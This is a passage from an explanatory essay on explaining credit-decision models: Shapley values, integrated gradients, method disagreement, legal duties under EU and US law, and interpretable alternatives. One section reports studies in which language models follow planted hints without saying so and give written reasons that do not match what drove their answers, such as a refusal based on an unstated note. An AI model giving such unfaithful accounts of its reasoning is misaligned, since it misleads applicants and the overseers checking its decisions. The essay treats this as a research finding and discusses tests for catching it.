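where x′ is now the reference applicant and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In the small network, the third unit contributes nothing on the first half of the line and switches on at the midpoint. The gradient for missed payments is therefore 7 for half the way and 27 for the other half, an average of 17. For card use it is 3 and then 23, an average of 13. These equal the Shapley values because the third unit treats both inputs alike, but in other networks the two methods can disagree.

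Integrated gradients need far fewer calculations than exact Shapley values when there are many inputs. They do not work for models made of decision trees, which many lenders use, because their predictions change in jumps and have no useful gradient. At a bank with a neural network, integrated gradients are mainly a tool for staff who must show a banking supervisor that they know what the network relies on.

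### The Bank of England's mortgage model

The computer scientists Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen helped bring these methods into central banking. They developed Quantitative Input Influence, a method that changes a model's inputs and estimates their Shapley values, and presented it at a computer security conference in 2016. Three years later they applied it to mortgages with Philippe Bracke and Carsten Jung in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England working paper (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019). They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then examined it without using its inner workings.

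Jung and Bracke (2019) report in their summary that the data covered 6 million UK mortgages. They argue that no single explanation suits everyone. Besides explanations of individual cases and of the whole model, managers and regulators may want to know how the model differs from a simpler one, what shape each relationship in it has, and how it will behave in new conditions. The team described the whole model by averaging thousands of individual explanations.

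The main drivers, such as the current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, were those that economists would have expected. With few exceptions, they were also the same as in a simple linear model. This is reassuring for a supervisor. Part of what the complex model added was considerable variation in its explanations between groups of loans, which a single average would have hidden.

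The hardest question was what the complex model would predict under new conditions. A linear model extends its straight line to an interest rate of 10 per cent even if no borrower in the data paid that much. The complex model has no such line, so testing is the only way to learn what it would predict there. The team ran simulations on unfamiliar data but concluded that notable uncertainties remained. Shapley values describe predictions the model has already made, so a bank that relied on them alone to show that its model was sound would miss this problem.

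Later studies used similar methods to learn about the economy as well as the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence interpreting default* (2022) examined defaults among Italian firms between 2009 and 2019. When financial conditions worsened, indicators of liquidity and debt became more important to the predictions. A bank could use that finding to decide which inputs to watch in a downturn.

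### Statistical tests on Shapley values

When a network relies on a variable, economists want to know whether the variable helps to predict the outcome or the network has picked up noise. Shapley values cannot answer this by themselves, because they describe the network faithfully even when it is wrong. In a linear regression, economists test whether the variable's coefficient differs from zero. A neural network has no such coefficient, because very different sets of weights can describe the same model.

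Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, another Bank of England project, offers a substitute called a Shapley regression. The economist trains the network on one part of the data, calculates Shapley values for cases in another part, and fits the actual outcomes to those values:

yᵢ = φ₀ + β₁φ₁(xᵢ) + … + βₙφₙ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

In this equation, yᵢ is what happened in case i, φ₀ is the reference prediction, each φₖ(xᵢ) is the Shapley value of one variable, and εᵢ is the remaining error. A variable's coefficient β should be close to 1 if the network has learned the variable's effect perfectly, and close to 0 if the variable's contributions are only noise. The economist then tests whether β is significantly greater than 0.

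Joseph's framework can also report interactions as separate terms, and for the lender's network it recovers the 7, the 3 and the 20 exactly. Suppose the lender could observe a new group of borrowers with both marks. The Shapley values would not depend on how many of them defaulted, but the test's β would. If 35 per cent defaulted, the 20-point term would have a β of 1. If 25 per cent did, β would be 0.5, because only half of the extra risk was real. If 15 per cent did, β would be 0, and the lender would know that the third unit had learned a pattern that did not hold for new borrowers.

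Joseph (2019) illustrated the method for general readers with a network that predicted changes in unemployment a year ahead. Growth in private debt accounted for about 8.4 per cent of the model's output for the UK, and the relationship was strongly significant. Faster debt growth went with higher future unemployment when debt growth was below average, but with lower future unemployment when it was above average. An economist using a linear regression would have had to suspect this reversal and add it by hand. The network fitted the data about 11 per cent better than a linear model for the UK and about 36 per cent better for the US.

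The tests are valid only if the test sample is small enough relative to the training sample. The more slowly a network learns, the smaller the test sample must be, and networks often learn slowly. The two samples can be equally large if the network's error shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, but if it shrinks only with the fourth root, 10,000 training cases allow a test on no more than 100. Joseph proposes dividing the data into many parts, using each in turn as the test sample, and reporting the median result. This uses all the data, but a 95 per cent confidence interval must then be treated as a 90 per cent one.

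A significant β shows that the network's use of debt growth helps to predict unemployment, but it is not evidence of causation, so it does not show that a government could lower unemployment by restricting debt. Joseph's paper therefore benefits from applying the method to randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. In these experiments, the method can show how a treatment's effect varies between people without the researcher having to guess the pattern in advance.

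Economists elsewhere have taken up Shapley regression. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), a study of how inflation relates to the state of the economy, uses it to test whether individual variables matter in models that economists often treat as black boxes.

More recent work from the Bank of England gives less reason for confidence in the Shapley values on which such tests depend. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, created artificial data with 50 inputs whose true importance they knew. They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. When the inputs were independent, the rankings were almost perfect. When the inputs were mildly correlated (typically about 0.2), agreement with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over 500 repetitions,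 some rankings were closer to the reverse of the true ranking than to the true ranking itself.

This experiment is more relevant to the economist's question than to the applicant's. Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had computed. If a model relies on the wrong one of two correlated inputs, a faithful explanation will reproduce the error. That would mislead an economist about unemployment, but a refused applicant would still learn why the model refused her. Cickovic and Serafino suggest testing how a model responds to structured "what if" changes, and grouping related inputs so that each group is explained as a whole, much as Sudjianto and Burakov do with card balances and limits.

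## Whether the explanations meet the legal duties

A lender can calculate Shapley values, find a counterfactual, send the applicant a letter, and still not give her what the law promises. Post-hoc explanations have to satisfy four demands, some of which the law states more clearly than others:

| Demand | What it asks | Where the law comes closest to requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match what the model computed? | EU: the procedure "actually applied". US: accurate reasons |
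| Stability | Would the lender give the same reasons if it repeated the exercise? | No explicit rule, but accuracy is hard to claim without it |
| Usefulness | Can the applicant understand the explanation and act on it? | EU: concise and easy to understand. US: specific reasons |
| Basis for contesting | Does it help her show that the decision was wrong? | EU: the right to contest an automated decision. US: mainly the right to dispute errors in her credit file |

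Researchers raised most of the doubts about faithfulness and stability between 2019 and 2022. Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on the other two demands and on reasons that language models themselves write.

### A biased model that looked fair

LIME and most Shapley software run the model on artificial cases, such as altered copies of the applicant's file. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest company could train its model to recognise these cases and behave well only on them.

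They started with models that were as biased as possible, because each used only race or sex to make its predictions. They then trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. When the detector took a record for a real person, the biased model decided. Otherwise an innocuous model decided, using an input unrelated to race or, in the credit data, the size of the loan payments relative to income. Real people therefore mostly got biased decisions, while the explanation software mostly saw the innocuous model. The table shows how often the explanation moved the sensitive input out of first place when the innocuous model used one input:

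| Data | Sensitive input | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that still matched the biased model in the SHAP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS scores, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool. To fool it, the company had to change between 9 and 25 per cent of the biased decisions, and when the innocuous model used two inputs, SHAP still ranked race first in about 30 per cent of cases. A disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an examiner who ran both might have noticed that something was wrong.

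The trick would fail on the lender's three-unit network because all four combinations of its two inputs belong to real applicants, so there are no artificial cases to detect. It works when inputs depend on each other, as a card balance, a credit limit and the share of credit in use do. Sudjianto and Burakov remove some impossible cases by replacing such inputs together, but they do not check whether the groups of inputs are consistent with each other. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

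Comparing refusal rates by race is a simpler test for this kind of fraud than examining an explanation, because a model that decides by race alone accepts one group and refuses the other. Slack and colleagues' result is therefore a strong reason not to accept an explanation as proof that a model is fair, but a weaker reason to distrust the letters of a lender that has not tried to deceive anyone.

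### Several tests of faithfulness

Even an honest lender has to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. Suppose its network starts with a 5 per cent risk of default and adds 20 percentage points if one or both of two credit bureaus report an unpaid debt. Both report one for a certain applicant, so her estimated risk is 25 per cent and the lender refuses her. The lender then has to decide how much the first bureau's report mattered, given that the second alone would have produced the same estimate.

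Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose file contains two reports, and either report alone raises the network's risk estimate by 20 points, as much as both together. Removing one report changes nothing, while adding one to a clean file raises the estimate by 20 points. The Shapley value of each report is the average of these two effects, 10 points. All three figures describe the network correctly, but a lender that only tested removing each report would conclude that neither was a reason for the refusal.

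*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* applies this concern to the way Nair and colleagues choose reasons for adverse action notices. Picking the factors with the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to picking the notice of a given length that scores best on one particular test of faithfulness. A lender that uses the method therefore also adopts that test, even if no one there has considered the alternatives.

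Lenders must also turn the shares into words, and they can make a mistake in doing so that no calculation will reveal. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large share for revolving credit does not show whether the problem was heavy use, a high balance or a low limit. If the lender writes "high balance" to someone with a modest balance but a tiny limit, the letter is wrong even though the shares add up correctly.

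### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded if the methods named different main inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

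The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each COMPAS defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings closer to opposite than to identical. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, which have 20 inputs, and at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. Disagreement therefore tends to be greater where a lender most needs an explanation.

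In a separate survey, academics and industry staff looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would trust. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two explanation methods can rank an applicant's inputs differently even when both are faithful to the network. A gradient shows how a small change in an input would affect the output, while a Shapley value compares the applicant with someone else. The US rule requires lenders to give the "principal" reasons for a decision but doesn't specify which kind of explanation to use. Two lenders with the same network could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, and both could defend their letters.

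*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. A loan applicant would then get the same reasons whichever method the lender used, but those reasons could still be wrong, because two methods can share a mistake.

The reasons a lender gives can also change when it retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) treats this as a compliance risk and tests for it by training 100 models of credit card default that differ only in their random starting points, then comparing how SHAP ranks the inputs in each. Any lender could run the same test. If a retrained model relies on different inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too, but an applicant may still question why the reasons she receives depend on a random starting point.

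### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

Many choices about how to explain a network's output are harmless when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault in a network, for example, benefits from trying several methods and comparing the results. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a refused loan is different, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank that wrote it. The bank therefore has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge.

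The lender could change the explanation by choosing a different explanation method, settings, model or comparison data, according to Bordt and colleagues. Its choice of reference applicant, for example, can make missed payments account for 17 points, 27 or none. On the German Credit data, a single method could produce more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. In another of their examples, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but the Shapley explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.

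The bank can do all this without lying, by running standard software, picking a defensible setting and reporting the result accurately. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner cannot show that such an explanation is wrong, because there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. They advise examiners who can run the model themselves to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

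That is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it does not help the applicant, who cannot run the model, or an examiner checking the letters the law requires the bank to send. Even without one true answer, a regulator could limit the bank's choice. Accountants can value the same stock of goods in several reasonable ways, so accounting rules restrict the methods and require companies to apply them consistently. A regulator could likewise fix the reference applicant and the method, and specify which counterfactuals a lender must report when there are many. The result would still be a convention, but the bank could no longer adjust it to suit each case.

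### Tests of commercial tools

The academic studies mostly used small public datasets and free software. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) evaluated the kind of products that lenders buy. Blattner and Spiess, working at Stanford with FinRegLab, examined diagnostic tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, and several open-source tools. The paper updated results they had first published in 2022.

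The clearest success was in fairness. The shorter paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools could improve measures of fairness by searching many alternative models for less discriminatory ones. Such a search doesn't require anyone to understand why one model is fairer than another, so the result supports Bordt and colleagues' preference for testing decisions directly. The paper also describes transparency in lending as largely a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, empowering consumers and taking risks responsibly.

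FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools hold promise and suggests that regulatory guidance could make lenders use them more consistently. It is more optimistic than the academic criticism, but it does not find that the tools already satisfy the law. Its call for guidance has had little success in the United States, where the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025.

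### Explanation and justification

An applicant may be told accurately that missed payments contributed 17 points and card use 13, and still not know what to do with that information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces this objection to Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who argued in 2017 that even an accurate list of contributions has little value unless it helps the person challenge the decision or have it put right.

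The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive makes the question more urgent by creating a new right. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a human review. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the date from which the provisions apply. The right covers any assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. It should therefore help an applicant whom a loan officer refused with the network's 35 per cent on the screen, even though she might have no claim under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

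Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that lenders cannot satisfy this right with the output of SHAP or LIME. Developers created such methods for their own use, and Górski warns that giving the results to consumers produces a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing she can use. The applicant also needs a justification that sets out the facts of her case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and connects them to the refusal with an argument she can follow.

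Górski compares the lender to a judge. Nobody asks a judge which neurons fired or what mood she was in, because the parties need reasons that support the judgment. A judge who relies on an expert's report also has to do more than say that the expert has decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. For the lender's small network, a justification might read:

> We do not lend when the expected risk of default is above 15 per cent. Your credit file shows missed payments on two accounts, and you are using most of your card limit. About 35 in 100 past customers with both problems did not repay. We found nothing in your application to suggest that your case is different. If the missed payments had a temporary cause, you can send us evidence and a member of staff will look at your application again.

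No explanation method could have produced the fourth sentence, because it is true only if someone read the application.

Some of Górski's evidence is indirect. The studies of confused users mainly involved lawyers, who saw documents with the influential passages highlighted and did not know how to interpret the highlighting. Borrowers may find a short list of reasons easier to understand. The comparison with judges also omits that a higher court can overturn a judgment if the written reasons are bad. Unless a bank will reconsider a refusal when its justification fails, it can give a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with the refusal. Earnest's staff did something similar when they picked the nearest reason from a menu.

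Under the CJEU's ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, the reasons given must be those actually applied, so a lender cannot justify a refusal instead of explaining how it was reached. If a combination of missed payments and high card use led to the refusal, for example, the lender first has to find that out and then say why it is a good reason not to lend. Górski does not reject technical explanations altogether, but leaves it to a person to turn them into something the consumer can act on.

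### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who fully understands why she was refused may still want to prove the refusal mistaken. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows that explanations help very little with this, although many writers have assumed that they help by revealing decisions that make no sense.

A decision tree trained on the German Credit data refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have lent her 1,382 marks. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved her chances. Most people would take this as proof that she should have had the loan.

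If a refused applicant and a nearly identical accepted one should receive the same answer, the counterfactual proves only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the mistake may be the acceptance. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a model accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, and its estimates in this range are twice the true figure. It gives an applicant with a true chance of 20 per cent an estimate of 40 per cent and refuses her. It gives another with a true chance of 26 per cent an estimate of 52 per cent and accepts her. The counterfactual correctly exposes the inconsistency, but the refusal was right and the acceptance was the mistake.

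Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that searches for a set of facts sufficient to determine a decision. They discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, arguing that even a counterfactual version relies too much on cases unlike the applicant's to detect nearby errors reliably. The results concern what follows logically from an explanation, so better software will not change them.

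They then propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks by the same procedure and all predict about equally well, but 30 would accept the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Either 30 or 70 of the networks are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct, so a network picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

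This seems a better reason to review the application than to grant the loan automatically, since most of the networks' estimates would still lead to refusal. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a decision is correct either. If ten versions of the lender's network estimated her risk at between 22 and 45 per cent, every estimate would lead to refusal, but all ten versions might have learned from the same 40 unrepresentative borrowers.

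Wrong data are a simpler ground for contesting the decision. If the missed payments belong to someone else, the applicant needs to see the data held about her and find out what the decision would have been with the correct entry. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs themselves.

An applicant's remaining ground for contesting the lender's decision is evidence the model never considered, such as proof that she missed the payments while in hospital. The network has no input for this evidence, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

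Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view easily covers the hospital records, and people already have an established right to access their own data. The case for making lenders disclose how often equally good models give different results is weaker, because it rests on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a recital about minimising errors. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training many models and opening one to queries would be costly and might expose trade secrets, but reply that a company that cannot help people challenge a decision should perhaps not automate it.

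Evidence about how an algorithm works is not always enough to win in court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) surveyed 168 legal cases in 19 jurisdictions. In all six cases about the liability of online platforms, the algorithm was fully examined, but the claims still failed on points of legal doctrine. Similarly, a borrower who is refused a loan in the United States has a right to accurate reasons, but lenders can generally turn down people who would have repaid, as long as they do not discriminate.

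### A defence of the current methods

Defenders of these methods can accept much of this criticism and reply that explanations should not be expected to replace a whole appeals process. Mike (2026) takes roughly this position in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. On that view, explainable AI is legally necessary because people cannot contest a decision without it, but it is not enough without human oversight, rights of challenge and impact assessments.

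Without an explanation, the refused applicant would not know which of several hundred entries in her file to check for errors. She also would not think to send the hospital records unless she knew that the missed payments had counted against her.

Unlike the other methods, counterfactuals also don't require anyone to trust an approximation of the network. The lender can check a statement such as "With low card use, your risk would have been 12 per cent" by running the network once. The lender may have had many other counterfactuals to choose from, and the one it gives may not mention everything that mattered. Still, this kind of explanation is close to what the CJEU suggested might be enough for credit profiling.

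For US notices, an honest lender can avoid several of the known problems by grouping related inputs, fixing the reference applicant in advance and calculating the shares exactly. Repeating the calculation then gives the same answer. With six groups of inputs, Sudjianto and Burakov need only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. Staff still have to check that the words in the letter match the facts in the file.

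This defence is convincing for the duty to name the main reasons for a refusal, but less so for the European duty, because an applicant who wants to contest a decision may need to know what the lender left out. It also depends on the lender being honest or on someone checking, since neither the applicant nor a judge can tell from the letter how the lender chose its contents. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the further objection that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret such explanations correctly. This objection applies more to a table of Shapley values than to a sentence about a card balance.

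### Reasons written by a language model

A lender might instead use a language model that reads the application and bank statements, writes out its reasoning and ends with a decision. Applicants would find this text much easier to read than Shapley values, and it might resemble the justification that Górski wants. The legal question is whether the reasons in the text led to the refusal.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that chain-of-thought explanations are often unfaithful, and that their apparent transparency is itself a danger in high-stakes decisions. A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the answer. Roughly, this means that the stated reasons must affect the answer, and the text must neither omit real causes nor add false ones.

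In the usual test, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several such studies, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In a loan application, the equivalent might be a note that another bank had refused the customer. The model could refuse the loan because of that note but give missed payments as the only reason.

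Models also do this without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by changing the input and found many cases in which the written reasoning did not account for what the model did. Some explanations gave a wrong cause, while others contained nothing false but left out an important part of the decision. Leaving out a principal reason is enough to break the US rule for lenders.

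According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that models relied more on their written steps when a problem required more computation and when their developers had trained them specifically for reasoning. Larger models without that training often bypassed the text.

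This is only partly reassuring for lenders. A model that has to add up a year of irregular income from bank statements probably needs to write down the steps, and the lender can check the arithmetic. But deciding that an applicant with missed payments and a high card balance is a poor risk takes hardly any computation, so the model may settle on a refusal at once and write its reasons afterwards. The research did not test credit decisions, but it suggests that the written reasons may be least reliable for the simple judgements that end in a refusal.

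Such a text should therefore not count as an explanation until the lender has tested it. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable test, which is to change the factors described as decisive and see whether the model's answer changes as the text implies. If the stated reason is missed payments, the lender can remove them from the file and run the model again, preferably several times because its answers may vary. If the model still rejects the application nearly every time, the letter would be false. If it now accepts, the lender has a counterfactual it can state truthfully.

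Finding omitted reasons is harder, because the lender has to change facts that the text never mentioned. Developers can also train models to give more faithful reasons, and *Position* and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) propose ways to do so. The second paper warns that researchers have validated their measures of faithfulness only on particular tasks. A model that scores well on puzzles may still give misleading reasons for refusing loans.

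It is safer to use the network for the decision and a language model only to write the letter, based on the applicant's file and the calculated shares. Górski is exploring a version of this, with added logical rules because a language model's output can include made-up facts. The lender can then check the letter against the file and the shares. If the letter mentions irregular income when the network used only missed payments and card use, a simple automatic check can stop it from reaching the applicant, who could not detect the error.

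## Using an interpretable model instead, and what it costs

A lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using an interpretable model, because people can read the model itself to see how it reaches a decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

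### An empirical claim and a moral one

Rudin claims that, in practice, using an interpretable model usually sacrifices little or no accuracy. This claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, like the entries in a credit file. Once analysts have prepared such data well, neural networks often predict no better than much simpler models. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

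The moral claim is that someone whose life may be damaged by a decision should not have to rely on an approximation of the reasons for it. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Officials also need to know what a score already includes. COMPAS, the tool used in Eric Loomis's sentencing, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

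Rudin suggests a law that would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. This law would depend almost entirely on the empirical claim, because a lender could keep its network by showing that it was slightly more accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter, rejecting black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". A lender that followed this advice might have to give up some accuracy, and it would need the moral claim to decide how much.

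Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. A lender with records of only 20 people who have both missed payments and high card use could hardly tell whether the network's estimate of 35 per cent or the scorecard's 18 per cent was closer to the truth, but a lender with records of 2,000 such people could. The argument is therefore weaker for a bank with millions of customers than for a small lender.

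### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held the first public challenge in explainable machine learning. The company released about 10,000 applications for loans secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions.

According to the summary on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal of FICO's competition was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team "did not follow the rules". That team, which included Rudin, submitted an interpretable model. The team's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), describes the rules as less strict, saying that FICO asked for explanations but not necessarily for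 a model people could read.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, later compared their model with others on the same data. They measured how well each model ranks applicants by risk, using the AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | AUC with the original inputs | AUC with inputs cut into steps |
|---|---|---|
| The team's two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |
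| A single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 0.764 | 0.800 |

The differences in the last column are much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was about 0.025. How the inputs were prepared mattered more than which model was used. Cutting the inputs into steps, such as "below 64" and "below 71", raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030.

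This is good evidence for the empirical claim, but it comes from an easy case. Ten thousand applications is a small dataset for a neural network, and FICO had already reduced each credit file to 23 meaningful facts. One of these was an "external risk estimate", which combines several signs of risk. An applicant who lost points for it would learn only that another score was low.

An IBM team of Dash, Günlük and Wei won the competition. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes their method, which learns short "if this and that" rules that people can also read directly. In the later comparison, it classified 71.1 per cent of cases correctly, against 73.8 per cent for the two-layer additive model, so the choice between interpretable models matters too.

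FICO concluded almost the opposite of what Rudin did, announcing that the winners had shown that complex algorithms "can also be explainable". To choose the winner, FICO measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction and how long they took to read, but not whether they would help an applicant.

### Additive models with learned curves

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting how long it takes for an event to occur, gives the general form as

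f(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one of the p inputs. Anyone can inspect the whole model by plotting the curves. Methods differ in how they learn them. As *FlagGAM* (2026) explains, explainable boosting machines build each curve from decision trees, while neural additive models train a separate small network for each input.

The challenge team's model assigned points in steps. For the external risk estimate, an applicant received 0.782 points if the estimate was below 64, 0.748 if it was below 71, 0.595 if it was below 76 and 0.768 if it was below 81. Everyone with a recorded value also received −1.094 points. An applicant with an estimate of 73 therefore received 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points towards a higher risk of default.

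If the lender in the running example recorded card use as a percentage, a learned curve, unlike a straight line, could stay flat up to half of the limit and then climb steeply. But the curve would be the same for everyone, whatever their payment record. With the lender's yes-or-no inputs, each curve has only two points, so the additive model is just a scorecard. It adds the effects in log odds and gives the applicant with both marks an 18 per cent risk.

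To fix this, the lender can add a term for the pair. Adding 0.87 to the log odds of anyone with both marks raises the estimate from 18 to 35 per cent, and the model is still easy to read. But pair terms cannot capture a jump in risk that occurs only when three marks are present together. Suppose everyone has a 5 per cent risk except people who have all three of missed payments, high card use and a short credit history, whose risk is 35 per cent. A model with only single and pair terms that fits everyone else must also estimate 5 per cent for this group.

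Pair terms can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that the usual methods make them too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each term to a simple, smooth hill shape. On six tabular datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

### Networks with monotonic constraints

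A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Without it, a model might predict higher risk for a longer credit history because of a quirk in the data, and the lender would have to give an applicant that absurd reason. An additive model made of steps is monotonic if no step has negative points. A neural network is monotonic if every weight is zero or above and it uses units, such as ReLU, whose output never falls when their input rises.

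The lender's three-unit network already meets this condition, since its weights of 7, 3 and 20 are all positive. A monotonic network can therefore contain the interaction that an additive model misses:

| Model | Estimated risk with both marks | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with learned curves | 18% | The whole effect of each input |
| The same model with one pair term | 35% | The whole effect of each input and of the pair |
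| Monotonic network | 35% | At any size, only the direction of each effect |

A monotonic network with thousands of units can be as opaque as any other. The constraint guarantees that paying down a card will never raise an applicant's predicted risk, but it does not explain why the lender refused her.

The constraint also rules out some real patterns. If, among people with clean records, heavy card users had a default risk of 3 per cent and light users 5 per cent, the network could not give heavy users the lower risk. With equal numbers in each group, its best estimate would be 4 per cent for both. With ReLU units, non-negative weights also let two marks together count for more than the sum of their separate effects, but never for less. The network therefore could not represent a case in which a second credit bureau's report of an unpaid debt adds nothing to the first.

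The challenge team's two-layer model is additive and monotonic. It sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, turns each group into its own probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities. Each group works as a small model that people can examine separately. Inputs in the same group can interact to some extent, but inputs in different groups do not interact on the log-odds scale. The team put missed payments in a separate group, so its model would also give the lender's applicant about 18 per cent.

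de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, describe what monotonic constraints cost an XGBoost model of loans from LendingClub. Accuracy changed only in the second decimal place, and the main variables stayed the same. But the constrained model pulled predictions towards the average, so some low-risk borrowers looked riskier and some eventual defaulters looked safer. In the challenge data, by contrast, the constraints had no visible cost.

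### How much accuracy a lender gives up

How much performance is lost by using an interpretable model depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using the F1 score, a measure of correct classification on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored nearly as well as XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but far worse on another (0.358 against 0.974). A neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.700 and 0.955 on the same two, so most of the larger gap came from using logistic regression rather than from requiring an interpretable model.

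*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models can compete with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small, but lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate. Boosted decision trees are often the stronger competitor, since they generally beat neural networks on tabular data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) finds that even newer additive networks often perform worse than XGBoost.

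*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, and for those tasks a dataset's characteristics helped to predict which method would do well. They helped less for classification, which includes predicting whether a borrower will default, so a lender has to test the methods on its own data. Models designed to be as small as possible took much longer to train.

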